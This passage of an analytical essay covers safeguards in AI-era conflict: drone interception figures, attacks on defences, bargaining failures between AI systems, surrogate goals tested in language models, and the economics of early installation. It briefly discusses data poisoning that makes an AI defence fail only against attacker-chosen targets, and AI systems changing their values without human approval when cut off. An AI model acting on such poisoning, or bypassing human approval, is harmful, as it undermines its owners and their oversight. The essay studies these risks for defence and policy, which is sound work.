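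People can also dismiss a real alarm. About 50 minutes before the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, two American soldiers in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft on their radar. The lieutenant they called was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. Like Petrov, he judged an ambiguous signal by what he knew of the wider situation, but he was wrong. A human check therefore prevents some false alarms but causes some missed attacks, and how many of each depends on what else the person knows.

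A government with secure retaliation can strike back even if it misses an attack, so it can wait for the first explosion to confirm that the alarm was real. Without that ability, it will be tempted to launch on warning, before the incoming missiles arrive. But the submarines that make waiting possible are expensive, and they don't protect cities from the first strike.

### More drones than interceptors

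Even a defence that identifies its targets perfectly can run out of interceptors. Suppose a city has 100 interceptors and each has a 90% chance of stopping a drone. If 100 drones attack, about ten get through. If 300 attack, about 210 get through, and the share stopped falls from 90% to 30%.

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of this so far. Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025, then recovered from 80.2% in December to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). One reason was a cheap new defence, small drones that chase and destroy other drones, which Ukraine tried in combat in 2025 and used on a large scale in 2026. According to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026), these interceptors had gained the advantage by the end of spring. Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about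 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's overall interception rate fell again.

The interception rates for jet-powered drones come from *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026), *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026), and *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

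| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | No figure | President Zelensky, cited by Fenbert |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% | Vivdych |
| Early December | 80% | 95–100% | Ukraine's commander-in-chief, quoted by Fenbert |

All of these figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have reasons to report success, and the categories of drone may differ from row to row. The trend is still plausible, but more jet drones got through in October than in September, even though the interception rate rose by 11 percentage points. Russia launched 2,730 jet drones in September, and about 1,230 were not shot down. In October, Ukraine destroyed 2,688, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*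 (2026). At an interception rate of 66%, Russia must have launched about 4,070, of which about 1,380 were not shot down.

Ukraine needed about half a year after the first large wave of jet drones to reach 80%. It had that time because the war was already in its fifth year and no single attack could decide it. In a three-week war, a defence that needs six months to adapt would have to stop the new drones with whatever it had on the first day.

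The United Arab Emirates had an expensive defence ready when Iran attacked in 2026. By 8 March it reported shooting down 1,342 of 1,422 drones, or 94%, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). Fainberg and Fadlon (2026), in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, give rates above 95% for the whole five weeks, but warn that wartime censorship makes them hard to verify. The UAE stopped publishing interceptions after 9 March and then reported only how many drones and missiles it detected, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

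A defence with a high interception rate may also run out of interceptors. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann estimated that the UAE may have used 20 to 40% of its ballistic missile interceptors in the first 48 hours, according to Hvylya's *Burned through 40% of interceptor stockpiles*. A later estimate in The Jerusalem Post was that the UAE and Kuwait had used roughly 75% of their Patriot interceptors. Both are outside estimates, since neither country publishes its stocks.

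Installed defences can fail when they run short of interceptors, as Ukraine's did in the autumn of 2026. Ukraine shot down 26 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, about 8% of the 331 that Russia probably launched, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). Ukraine had the launchers and trained crews, but many launchers were empty because the United States was delaying deliveries of new interceptors.

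The usual remedy is several layers of defence, with cheap weapons for cheap drones and expensive missiles only for what nothing else can stop. A Shahed costs $20,000 to $50,000, according to an estimate in Middle East Eye, so a defender who fires a missile worth millions at each one will run out of money before the attacker does. But every layer needs its own crews, training and spare parts, and an attacker can make a cheap layer obsolete, as Russia did with its jet drones. Ukraine's F-16s now shoot down 40% of those drones, and the air force is short of missiles for the F-16s.

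### An enemy that has studied the defence

A defence that has stood in the same place for years gives an enemy time to work out how to beat it. After Soviet-built missiles destroyed many of its aircraft in 1973, Israel spent nine years preparing for them. On 9 June 1982 it flew decoy drones towards Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. The Syrians switched on their radars to shoot at the decoys, revealing the radars' positions, and Israel destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day.

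Automatic rules are especially exposed to this kind of study because they respond the same way every time. If an enemy learns that Aegis fires at anything above a certain speed, it can fly its missiles below that speed, or send cheap decoys above it until the ship runs out of missiles. Russia already mixes decoys with its attack drones and keeps changing their routes and altitudes. Horowitz and colleagues warn that machine learning systems are also vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that the system learns the wrong thing. A poisoned defence could pass its owner's tests and fail only against the aircraft the attacker had chosen.

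Militaries respond by keeping some settings secret for wartime and changing the others often. Crews can't practise openly with the secret settings, and allied pilots may not know what will make a battery fire at them. Each change also needs new tests, so a military that changes its settings every week but needs a month to test them will fight with untested settings.

### When the attacker controls the defence

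A defence that can shoot or shut things down is worth capturing. Scharre warned in a 2016 paper that hackers could turn large numbers of autonomous weapons against their own side, which he calls mass fratricide. This has not yet happened to any army. Attackers already take over defences in computer networks. The servers captured in the PHP2Shell campaign were reportedly firewalls, which are meant to keep intruders out.

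One remedy is a switch that software can't override, such as the key on an Aegis ship, but someone has to be close enough to turn it. An army that has sent 10,000 drones over the horizon would need some other way to stop them, and any radio link for doing so gives an attacker another way to hack them.

Another remedy is to buy different systems from different suppliers, so that one flaw doesn't disable them all. The UAE has American, Russian, South Korean and Israeli air defences. Fainberg and Fadlon say this variety helps because the layers back each other up, but that the systems may use different data links and command procedures. Poor connections between radars helped cause the Patriot shootings in 2003, but connecting systems well can also let an intruder move from one to the next. A sensible compromise may be to let the systems share radar data but not order each other to fire, though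 an intruder could still send false data.

### When a defence looks like a weapon

The other side can't always tell a defence from preparations for an attack. Aegis protects ships but also takes part in strikes with Tomahawk cruise missiles, according to Nicholas Fronzo, Aegis programme director at a Navy research centre, quoted by Watermolen. The launchers on an Aegis ship can hold both defensive missiles and Tomahawks, and nobody can see from outside which are loaded.

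Russia and the United States argued for years over whether a missile defence base in Romania could also fire cruise missiles. NATO declared the base, which uses a land version of the Aegis system, operational in 2016 to defend Europe against missiles from the Middle East. Russia objected that the base's launchers could fire Tomahawks, which a 1987 treaty banned from land. The United States replied that the base lacked the equipment and software to do so. In August 2019, weeks after leaving the treaty, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test didn't show that the Romanian base could fire cruise missiles, but it made Russia's complaint harder to dismiss.

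Inspections could settle such a dispute. Leaked documents from early 2022 show that the United States offered to let Russia check that there were no Tomahawks at the base, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later, before any inspection took place. Inspectors who can confirm what a launcher holds may also learn how to defeat it, and a navy that promises to load only defensive missiles gives up some firepower.

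The timing of a defence affects how threatening it looks. If a government scatters its aircraft and switches its ships to automatic fire during a crisis, its rival may conclude that an attack is hours away. The same measures cause much less alarm if they have been routine for years, so a government that installs a defence early can avoid making its most alarming moves during a crisis. Missile shields are an exception, because they can threaten the other side's ability to retaliate even if they are built slowly and openly.

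## Can AI systems agree on limits once a conflict has begun?

An agreement needs the enemy's consent, and governments have taken months or years to conclude even simple ones. AI systems might bargain much faster, but they could still fail to reach a deal even when fighting would leave both sides worse off. The best-developed remedies for such failures between AI systems may have to be in place before anyone makes a demand.

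### Fighting over something both could divide

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London, calls a conflict costly if there is another outcome that everyone involved would prefer. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, want the same data centres, worth 100 units. Both know that A would win a fight 60% of the time and that each would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. A can expect 50 units from a fight and B 30, so both would do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70.

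Hidden information can make such a split impossible. If A has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 90%, it expects 80 units from a fight. B doesn't know about the weapon and still expects 30, so together they want 110 units when only 100 are available. A could tell B about the weapon, but A would make the same claim if it didn't have one, so B has little reason to believe it. Proving that the weapon exists might show B how to counter it.

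Fighting can make a deal possible by revealing information that talks could not. Once A has used the weapon, B knows that it has only a 10% chance of winning and can expect to gain nothing from further fighting. Both sides would now accept any split that gives A at least 80 units. By then, however, the attack may have destroyed some of the data centres.

AI systems may have better ways to share such information. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* suggests that an AI system could let an opponent inspect a copy of it until the opponent understands what commitments it has made. AI systems could also build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. The essay says they might still fight, partly because of strategic pressures early in the development of such systems. Inspection also has problems, since the copy might be fake, and a genuine copy shows the enemy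 where to attack.

### Two demands for 60%

Commitments can cause a conflict even when neither side has a secret weapon. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands during that delay, they find out too late that the demands add up to 120%.

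Suppose the first AI locks in its demand at noon and the second plans to follow 30 seconds later. If verification takes a minute, the second AI learns of the first demand at 12:01, when its own successor is already bound. If verification takes ten seconds, it learns of the demand 20 seconds before it would have acted and can still settle for 40%, but it will do so only if it prefers that to a fight.

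The effect of the delay is easy to calculate if each AI picks a random moment within some period *w*. With a verification delay of *d*, the chance that both lock in before either can see the other's commitment is

1 − (1 − d/w)².

If the period is an hour, the chance of incompatible demands is 31% with a delay of ten minutes, about 3% with a delay of one minute, and less than 0.1% with a delay of one second.

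Real AIs would have a reason to commit early rather than at a random moment, because whoever commits first gets 60% and leaves the other with 40%. Both may therefore commit as soon as the dispute begins. If they do so within a second of each other, even a two-second delay in verification is too long. Faster verification prevents the clash only if at least one of them checks for the other's commitment before making its own.

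One remedy is a conditional commitment, such as "demand 60% unless the other side has already made an incompatible demand". But DiGiovanni points out that an AI might reject this and prefer a demand it can't withdraw, because an opponent who sees that the AI will back down has a strong incentive to make a high demand.

### Burning money instead of doing harm

A surrogate goal makes threats harmless if someone carries them out, but it doesn't stop them from being made. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it a year later in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

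*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains a surrogate goal with a business dispute. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides for him, and he makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, Bob loses the market, as he would have if it had given in to the original threat. If it refuses and Alice burns her $100, Bob loses nothing.

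Suppose Alice makes ten threats like this, Bob's agent refuses two of them, and each advertising campaign would have cost Bob $1,000 in sales. The surrogate goal saves him $2,000, while Alice wins as many concessions as before.

This works only if the agent responds to both threats in the same way and Alice believes it does. She also needs a reason to switch, because she gains nothing by threatening to burn money instead of threatening to buy advertisements. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising. But if Alice ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, he has changed how his agent handles real threats. DiGiovanni's version instead makes the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for Alice to carry out.

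A cheaper threat has a price for Bob, which *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) examines with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of both sides' gains from a deal. Let *T* be what the target loses if the threat is carried out, *C* what it costs the threatener, and *α* how credible the threat is, from 0 to 1. The rule then has the target pay

R = α(T − C)/2.

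If Alice makes a fully credible threat that would cost Bob $1,000 and herself $100, Bob pays $450. If she can make an equally frightening threat for $80, he pays $460. The extra $10 is a small price for removing the harm, but Bob has to know Alice's costs to keep it small. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this as a key obstacle, since neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

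A military surrogate goal might make an AI system treat ten enemy missiles fired into an empty stretch of sea as seriously as ten missiles hitting a port. This could redirect a threat meant only to coerce from the port to the sea. It would do nothing against an enemy that wants to destroy the port so it can land troops there, because firing missiles into the sea doesn't help with the landing. Surrogate goals therefore apply only to coercion, which is one part of a war.

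### A mock war

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in bargaining that benefits every side. Another kind replaces a real fight with a simulated one. In the original data centre dispute, the two AIs could agree to draw lots instead of fighting if their talks fail, with A having a 60% chance of winning. A would then expect 60 units instead of 50, and B 40 instead of 30. Neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair split.

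To settle a conflict by lottery, systems A and B have to agree on the odds, and the loser has to hand over the data centres. A may insist on a 70% chance of winning, while B insists on 50% each. Researchers call this the selection problem. It can bring back the disagreement that the lottery was supposed to make harmless.

The replacement can still be a conflict, but a less destructive one. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs argue over which values to build into a more powerful successor. One demands half the influence, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their improved programs make the same demands, but if the talks fail, both try to seize control without using doomsday devices.

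The most serious objection is that making conflict less destructive encourages tougher demands. An AI that would have asked for 50% for fear of a real war may ask for 60% once it expects a mock one. If its opponent then refuses to take part in the mock war, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. DiGiovanni replies that each side should join only if its participation doesn't lead the other to demand more. Researchers haven't settled how strict this condition has to be. An AI might demand 60% whether or not its opponent joins, in which case the opponent's joining meets a simple version of the condition. But the AI might have demanded only 50% if it had known from the start that the opponent would stay out.

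*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) presents a method that leaves the harm from losing almost unchanged. Its example uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each driver loses 9 units in a crash, and the best outcome gives them 6 units in total. The drivers first play the game with tokens. If the tokens crash, the drivers choose the best outcome instead and pay an outsider 24 units between them. This leaves each driver at −9, the same as in a real crash.

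The outsider buys this claim from the drivers beforehand. If each driver dares one time in six, the tokens show a crash once in 36 games. The claim pays 24 units in a crash, so it is worth two thirds of a unit. The drivers split that price, which leaves each a third of a unit better off whatever the tokens show. Their incentives stay the same because they still lose from a token crash. If AI systems at war did this, the loser of the mock war would have to give an outsider as much as the real war would have destroyed, which is possible with money or computing power but not with lives.

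Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested simpler methods on random two-player games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Improvements existed much more often when the players could pay each other, but payments tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use.

### What transparency can guarantee

Even if an improvement exists, each side has to want it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines whether they would when the sides are programs that can read each other's code before they act.

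In the main example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first time slot is worth 3 points to the first owner and 1 to the second, and the second slot is worth the reverse. A third slot is worth 1 point to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither owner gets any points. This can happen if each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot because it expects the other to yield.

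A renegotiation program also checks whether the other program can renegotiate, and works out what would happen if both stuck to their original plans. If that result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Here they could move the meeting to the third slot, so that each owner gets 1 point.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each player does at least as well by choosing a more flexible program of this kind. If all players do so, each gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 point for each player.

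The guarantee is weaker in a war. In the dispute over the data centres, the worst efficient outcome for either A or B is to hand over everything without a fight and get nothing. Both expect more than nothing from fighting, so the theorem doesn't rule out their war. It does rule out a war that would leave either of them worse off than surrender, such as one that destroys the data centres and much else. Those are the wars most worth preventing, but many terrible wars leave the winner better off than surrender would have.

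The proof also assumes that the programs can read each other exactly, that the players choose them independently, and that nobody expects to be punished for offering to renegotiate. DiGiovanni concedes in a later agenda that the program behind the minimum guarantee needs reworking. The program offers its fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder, which makes the assumption about punishment doubtful. Making the offer conditional looks like a simple fix, but DiGiovanni hasn't yet confirmed that it works.

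### Does the surrogate goal have to come first?

DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals "arguably" work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise there is again a temptation to demand more. Suppose Bob plans to give his agent a surrogate goal next week and today orders it never to leave the market. He is willing to be stubborn because he expects that refusing a threat will soon do him no harm. His plan makes him a tougher opponent, so Alice has good reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten him with advertisements.

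If Bob first adopts the surrogate goal and then lets the agent decide what to refuse, the agent has no reason to become more stubborn, because it dislikes burned money as much as it dislikes advertisements.

Nobody has proved this argument as a theorem. It is strongest if an AI must make the same demands it would have made had it known that the other side would not take part. Researchers still debate this strict condition. The argument seems weaker for old commitments. If Bob gave his order before he had heard of surrogate goals, he expected refused threats to hurt him, so Alice has less cause to complain.

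A separate open question is whether a side that moves second can still use a safe Pareto improvement. There is no published proof either way. The 2024 proof covers players who commit independently, so it doesn't apply directly when one AI announces an irreversible demand and the other has to respond. DiGiovanni warns that if safe Pareto improvements are harder to encourage in that situation, a side that waits too long might lose the chance to use them. Unpublished work suggests that the core of the proof doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but the researchers still have to check this.

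An AI that has irrevocably committed itself to reject any substitute for real war can't later accept a mock war.

If the argument about surrogate goals is right, a surrogate goal would have to be in place before the first binding demand, which may come well before the first shot and even before anyone recognises a warning sign. That deadline is unusually early, because most safeguards can still change the result if they work before the decisive point.

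### Teaching language models to fear burned money

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiments with surrogate goals in language models. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each in three versions. Someone made an ordinary threat in the first, threatened to burn their own money in the second, and made a pointless threat in the third, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each version, in which the model had to give in or refuse. They wanted it to give in to money-burning threats as often as it had originally given in to ordinary ones, and to ignore the pointless ones.

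The simplest method was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on examples of the desired answers. They used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.

The last method used scaffolding, a program that calls the model several times. In one call, the model checks whether somebody is threatening to burn money. If so, another call rewrites this as an ordinary threat, and a further call responds to the rewritten version. The call that responds doesn't include the original threat, so the response can't rely on the argument that burning money does the model's user no harm. In a variant, the researchers fine-tuned the model that did the rewriting.

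Another 1,216 scenarios, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash, involved burning money but no coercion. A good method should leave the model's choices in these scenarios unchanged. The figures in the last column are rough averages.

| Method | Treats both kinds of threat alike | Change in choices when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | A little over 5 percentage points |
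| Prompt, without written reasoning | Much worse than the other methods | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Scaffolding | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Scaffolding is probably the best choice, since it handled threats almost as well as fine-tuning and changed other behaviour least. It also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, mostly because the model refused more questions. But scaffolding depends on the model doing each step reliably. GPT-3.5 refused so many rewriting requests that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

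All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow a plain prompt better. More importantly, nobody was actually making the threats. The experiment showed that a model can respond to two kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but it didn't test whether an opponent would believe this and switch to the harmless kind. The choices were also simple. A military system can often do more than give in or refuse, for example by shooting down the missiles, and it isn't clear what the matching response to missiles aimed at the sea would be.

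### Could machine speed help?

Fast negotiators have an advantage if a deal must be reached before the decisive point in a conflict. If two AIs need ten minutes to inspect each other's code, they could finish during a network battle like those in the laboratory, which lasted 48 minutes to 12 hours. They would barely finish during a missile's 12-minute flight, and they could not finish during an exchange that lasted seconds.

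But speed also helps AIs make rash commitments. In the 60% example, the chance of a clash depends on how long verification takes relative to the period in which the AIs commit. If both become 100 times as fast, a ten-minute delay within an hour becomes a six-second delay within 36 seconds, and the chance of a clash is still 31%. Speed reduces the danger only if verification speeds up more than commitment does. Verification will probably speed up less, because sending a binding order takes a moment, while checking one may require analyzing an unfamiliar and hostile system.

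Some limits don't require anyone to read the enemy's code. Two AIs fighting over computer networks could agree to leave hospitals alone for ten minutes. Each could check its own hospitals' logs and renew the truce if the attacks had stopped. A side that cheated would gain little in ten minutes and lose the next truce. Fast systems could renew the truce many times a day and gradually add power stations or water supplies. Nobody has tested this between fighting AI systems, and current models may be poor at it. In the job negotiations described earlier, models without a clock nearly always failed to reach a deal in time.

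The AIs would also need permission to make concessions. If officers take 20 minutes to approve each one, an offer of a ten-minute truce will expire before anyone can accept it. DiGiovanni describes a similar problem with a rule that an AI may never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. The exception would need careful limits, because an enemy might trigger it by jamming communications, and a faulty system might mistake a harmful new goal for a surrogate one. It is much safer to give an AI advance permission to accept a short truce over hospitals, since its goals stay the same and the truce ends by itself.

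## How much is it worth to install a safeguard early?

Giving an AI system permission to accept a short truce costs almost nothing in peacetime. Most safeguards cost much more, and their owners may never need them. Whether to install one now or wait for a conflict depends largely on the chance that a safeguard begun late will be ready in time. Nobody knows that chance, so the calculations below use illustrative numbers to show which assumptions matter.

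### The odds of being in time

Suppose there is no warning. A safeguard that its owner orders at the first hostile act is then in time only if the conflict lasts longer than the lead time. Suppose also that half of all conflicts are fast, with a mean time to outcome of one hour, and half are slow, with a mean of 180 days. If both kinds follow an exponential distribution, the chance that a conflict with mean *m* is still undecided after a time *t* is e^(−t/m). With a lead time of *L* days, the chance of being in time is

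q = ½e^(−24L) + ½e^(−L/180).

For a lead time of 30 days, the first term is practically zero and the second is half of 0.846, so *q* is about 42%. For three days, *q* is about 49%. Cutting the lead time by 90% therefore raises *q* by only about seven percentage points.

A safeguard that takes days to install covers at most 50% of conflicts, because the fast ones are over before it is ready. One that takes an hour would cover 68%, and one that takes ten minutes would cover 92%. But a response can be ready within ten minutes only if somebody has built and tested nearly all of it beforehand, so in practice only safeguards installed before a conflict starts cover the fast half.

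An owner who expects a warning slightly shorter than the lead time is hardly better off than one who expects none. With a 30-day lead time, ten days of warning raise the chance that the safeguard is in place in time from 42% to 45%, while 30 days raise it to 100%.

### From odds to value

Suppose the chance of a conflict is 1% a year, a conflict causes a loss of 1,000 units, and a safeguard halves this loss if it is ready in time. With early installation, the expected loss is 1% of 500, or 5 units a year. An owner who waits loses 500 units in 42% of conflicts and 1,000 in the other 58%, which averages 790 per conflict, or 7.9 units a year. Early installation therefore saves about 2.9 units a year, not counting upkeep.

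In general, the yearly gain is

G = p × s × D × (1 − q),

where *p* is the yearly chance of conflict, *D* the loss, *s* the share of it that the safeguard prevents, and *q* the chance that late installation works.

The gain from installing a safeguard early can vanish if it alarms a rival. If early installation raises the yearly chance of conflict to *p′*, the owner expects to lose 500 × *p′* units a year, compared with 7.9 units from waiting. The two options break even when *p′* is about 1.6%. The break-even chance is (1 − sq)/(1 − s) times the original chance, however likely or damaging the conflict is. For a safeguard that prevents only a tenth of the damage, early installation stops being worthwhile if it raises the chance of conflict from 1% to 1.06%, so installing a weak defence early does more harm than good if it looks threatening.

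The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance that late installation works | Yearly gain from early installation | Yearly chance of conflict at which the gain vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 42% | 2.9 | 1.6% |
| Lead time of 3 days | 49% | 2.5 | 1.5% |
| Lead time of one year | 7% | 4.7 | 1.9% |
| Only 10% of conflicts are fast | 76% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 90% of conflicts are fast | 8% | 4.6 | 1.9% |
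| Original chance of conflict is 0.1% | 42% | 0.3 | 0.16% |
| Safeguard prevents a tenth of the loss | 42% | 0.6 | 1.06% |

By the same arithmetic, a safeguard that deters attackers, and so lowers the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8%, saves 3.9 units instead of 2.9.

The original case also overstates the value of late installation, because it treats a late safeguard as fully effective whenever it arrives before the decisive point. In a 60-day war, a defence that arrives on day 30 can't undo the first month's damage. If damage builds up evenly and a late safeguard halves only the damage after it arrives, early installation saves about 3.5 units a year.

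In computer networks, money spent before a break-in can have quite different effects from money spent after one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can pay to find flaws in an AI system beforehand or to repair it after a break-in. Faster repair shortens a break-in but doesn't make one less likely, so it is valuable if the damage grows every hour but nearly worthless if the intruder needs only a minute to copy the files.

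Finding flaws beforehand takes time. Suppose that *N* attacks are possible, that each round of testing has at least a chance *ε* of finding any given one, and that every repair works and lasts. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will have dealt with all the attacks, with probability 1 − *δ*, after at most

ln(N/δ)/ε

rounds, rounded up. For 1,000 attacks, a 5% chance of discovery and 99% confidence, that is 231 rounds, or more than four years of weekly tests. Twice as many attacks would add only 14 rounds, but halving the chance of discovery would double the time. AI testers that complete several rounds a day could shrink the four years to a few months. They still couldn't do it after the first shot of a fast conflict. And if new features keep adding attacks, the defender eventually covers each one but may never have covered all of them at the same moment.

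### The case for waiting

America's first missile shield shows the risk of building a safeguard too soon. President Richard Nixon proposed the Safeguard system in March 1969 to protect missile silos and bomber bases, and it cost nearly $6 billion, according to Brookings. During construction, a 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited the system to two sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one. That site, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, the date planned four years earlier, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977), and the House of Representatives moved to close it the next day.

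The Safeguard site had at least a limited defensive role from April 1975 until February 1976, according to Ronald Reagan Minuteman Missile State Historic Site's *The End of Safeguard* (2024). That is about ten months, though people often say the site worked for a single day. Gigafact (2025) attributes the closure to high costs, limited effectiveness and arms control concerns. The Army removed the missiles but kept one of the radars, which had a more general purpose, and adapted it for early warning.

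The calculation can also account for obsolescence. If the safeguard in the original case costs 20 units to install, it takes about seven years to save that much. If each year brings a 20% chance that a new kind of attack makes it useless, it lasts five years on average and saves 14.5 units, less than it costs. At 10% a year, it lasts ten years on average and saves 29 units, which makes it worth installing.

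Better AI may also make the safeguard cheaper. Suppose the price of 20 units falls by a fifth every year. Waiting one year saves 4 units and gives up protection worth 2.9, so the owner should wait. Waiting a second year saves 3.2, still slightly more than the protection lost. A third year would save less than 2.6, so the owner should buy after two years, at 12.8 units. Better AI can't make it feasible to install the safeguard during the conflict unless it cuts the lead time to minutes.

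The last reason to wait is that nobody yet knows what the threat will look like. A 2014 essay from the Global Priorities Project calls this nearsightedness. Specialised work on a distant risk may address the wrong danger, so it could have less than a tenth of the value of the same work done later. The essay assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Self-targeting drones are already in use, so the argument is now much weaker for weapons, though it still applies to AI systems with goals of their own.

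Companies often reason the same way about security. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, treat the freedom to postpone spending as an option, which is worth more when the benefits are more uncertain. Suppose a defence costs 12 units and is equally likely to be worth 30 or nothing. Buying it now gains 3 on average. Waiting a year to find out, and buying only if the threat is real, gains 7.5 on average, even if the delay loses 3 units of protection when the threat is real.

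Waiting a year helps only if the owner learns something useful in that time. In a quiet year, the owner can learn a lot about technology and prices but very little about how likely war is, because even with a 1% annual risk of war, 99% of years would be quiet. An owner who waits until the danger is obvious may be attacked before the safeguard is installed.

### What can't wait

Exercises provide some of the same information sooner. If a test revealed at once whether the defence in the last example was worth 30 units or nothing, the owner would gain an average of 9 units, before subtracting the cost of the test, instead of 7.5. Real exercises are less conclusive, but even RAND's short game about rogue AI agents exposed missing capabilities. Gordon and colleagues argue that companies can also reduce uncertainty by sharing information about attacks, which makes it rational for them to invest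 earlier.

Some measures are useful in so many situations that nearsightedness hardly affects their value. The 2014 essay lists money, political influence and people willing to work on the problem. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* asks which "no regret" investments would benefit a society even if no new risk appears, and Frelinger and Mueller designed their AGI Rideout strategy to help whatever course the technology takes. A backup generator, for example, helps a hospital through a network attack or a storm. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for comprehensive emergency response protocols. These would need updating, but an agency that has practised a protocol can revise it much faster than an agency without one could write it.

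Other measures lose their effect if they come late. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some problems should not be left to superintelligent AI, even if it will soon be able to solve them, though it accepts that some work, such as drug discovery, can wait. States are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, for example, and those norms could affect how large a drone army each country builds. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much.

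Uncertainty about who will win can be a reason to act early. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree in advance to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. By that reasoning, an owner who waits to learn who will win may wait until an agreement is no longer possible.

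### A buffer before everyone has it

A new AI capability is usually expensive at first, then becomes cheap. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer. During it, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They might train power grid operators, build the newest models into security software, or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic.

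A buffer gives defenders warning of a capability, but not of a particular attack. If criminals are seven months behind the best models, defenders have time to install most software patches but not to build a national backup network. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with its hacking model in April 2026, and researchers can forecast such capabilities earlier.

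Toner expects the buffer to be too short if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. She doesn't apply the idea to AI systems that try to take over. The buffer also gives little protection in a war between two states that both have the newest models.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) sort possible preparations by when they act. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or less attractive, for example through a credible threat of punishment. Defence keeps an attack from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. To avoid an attack on its power grid, a city must act before the attacker does, while a plan for restarting the grid can still help after the power fails. But engineers have to rehearse the restart beforehand, so even remedies need some early work.

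Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. Because defences become obsolete, an organisation that can replace them every year stays useful for much longer than a single defence, which may last three years.

### Armour for the sheep

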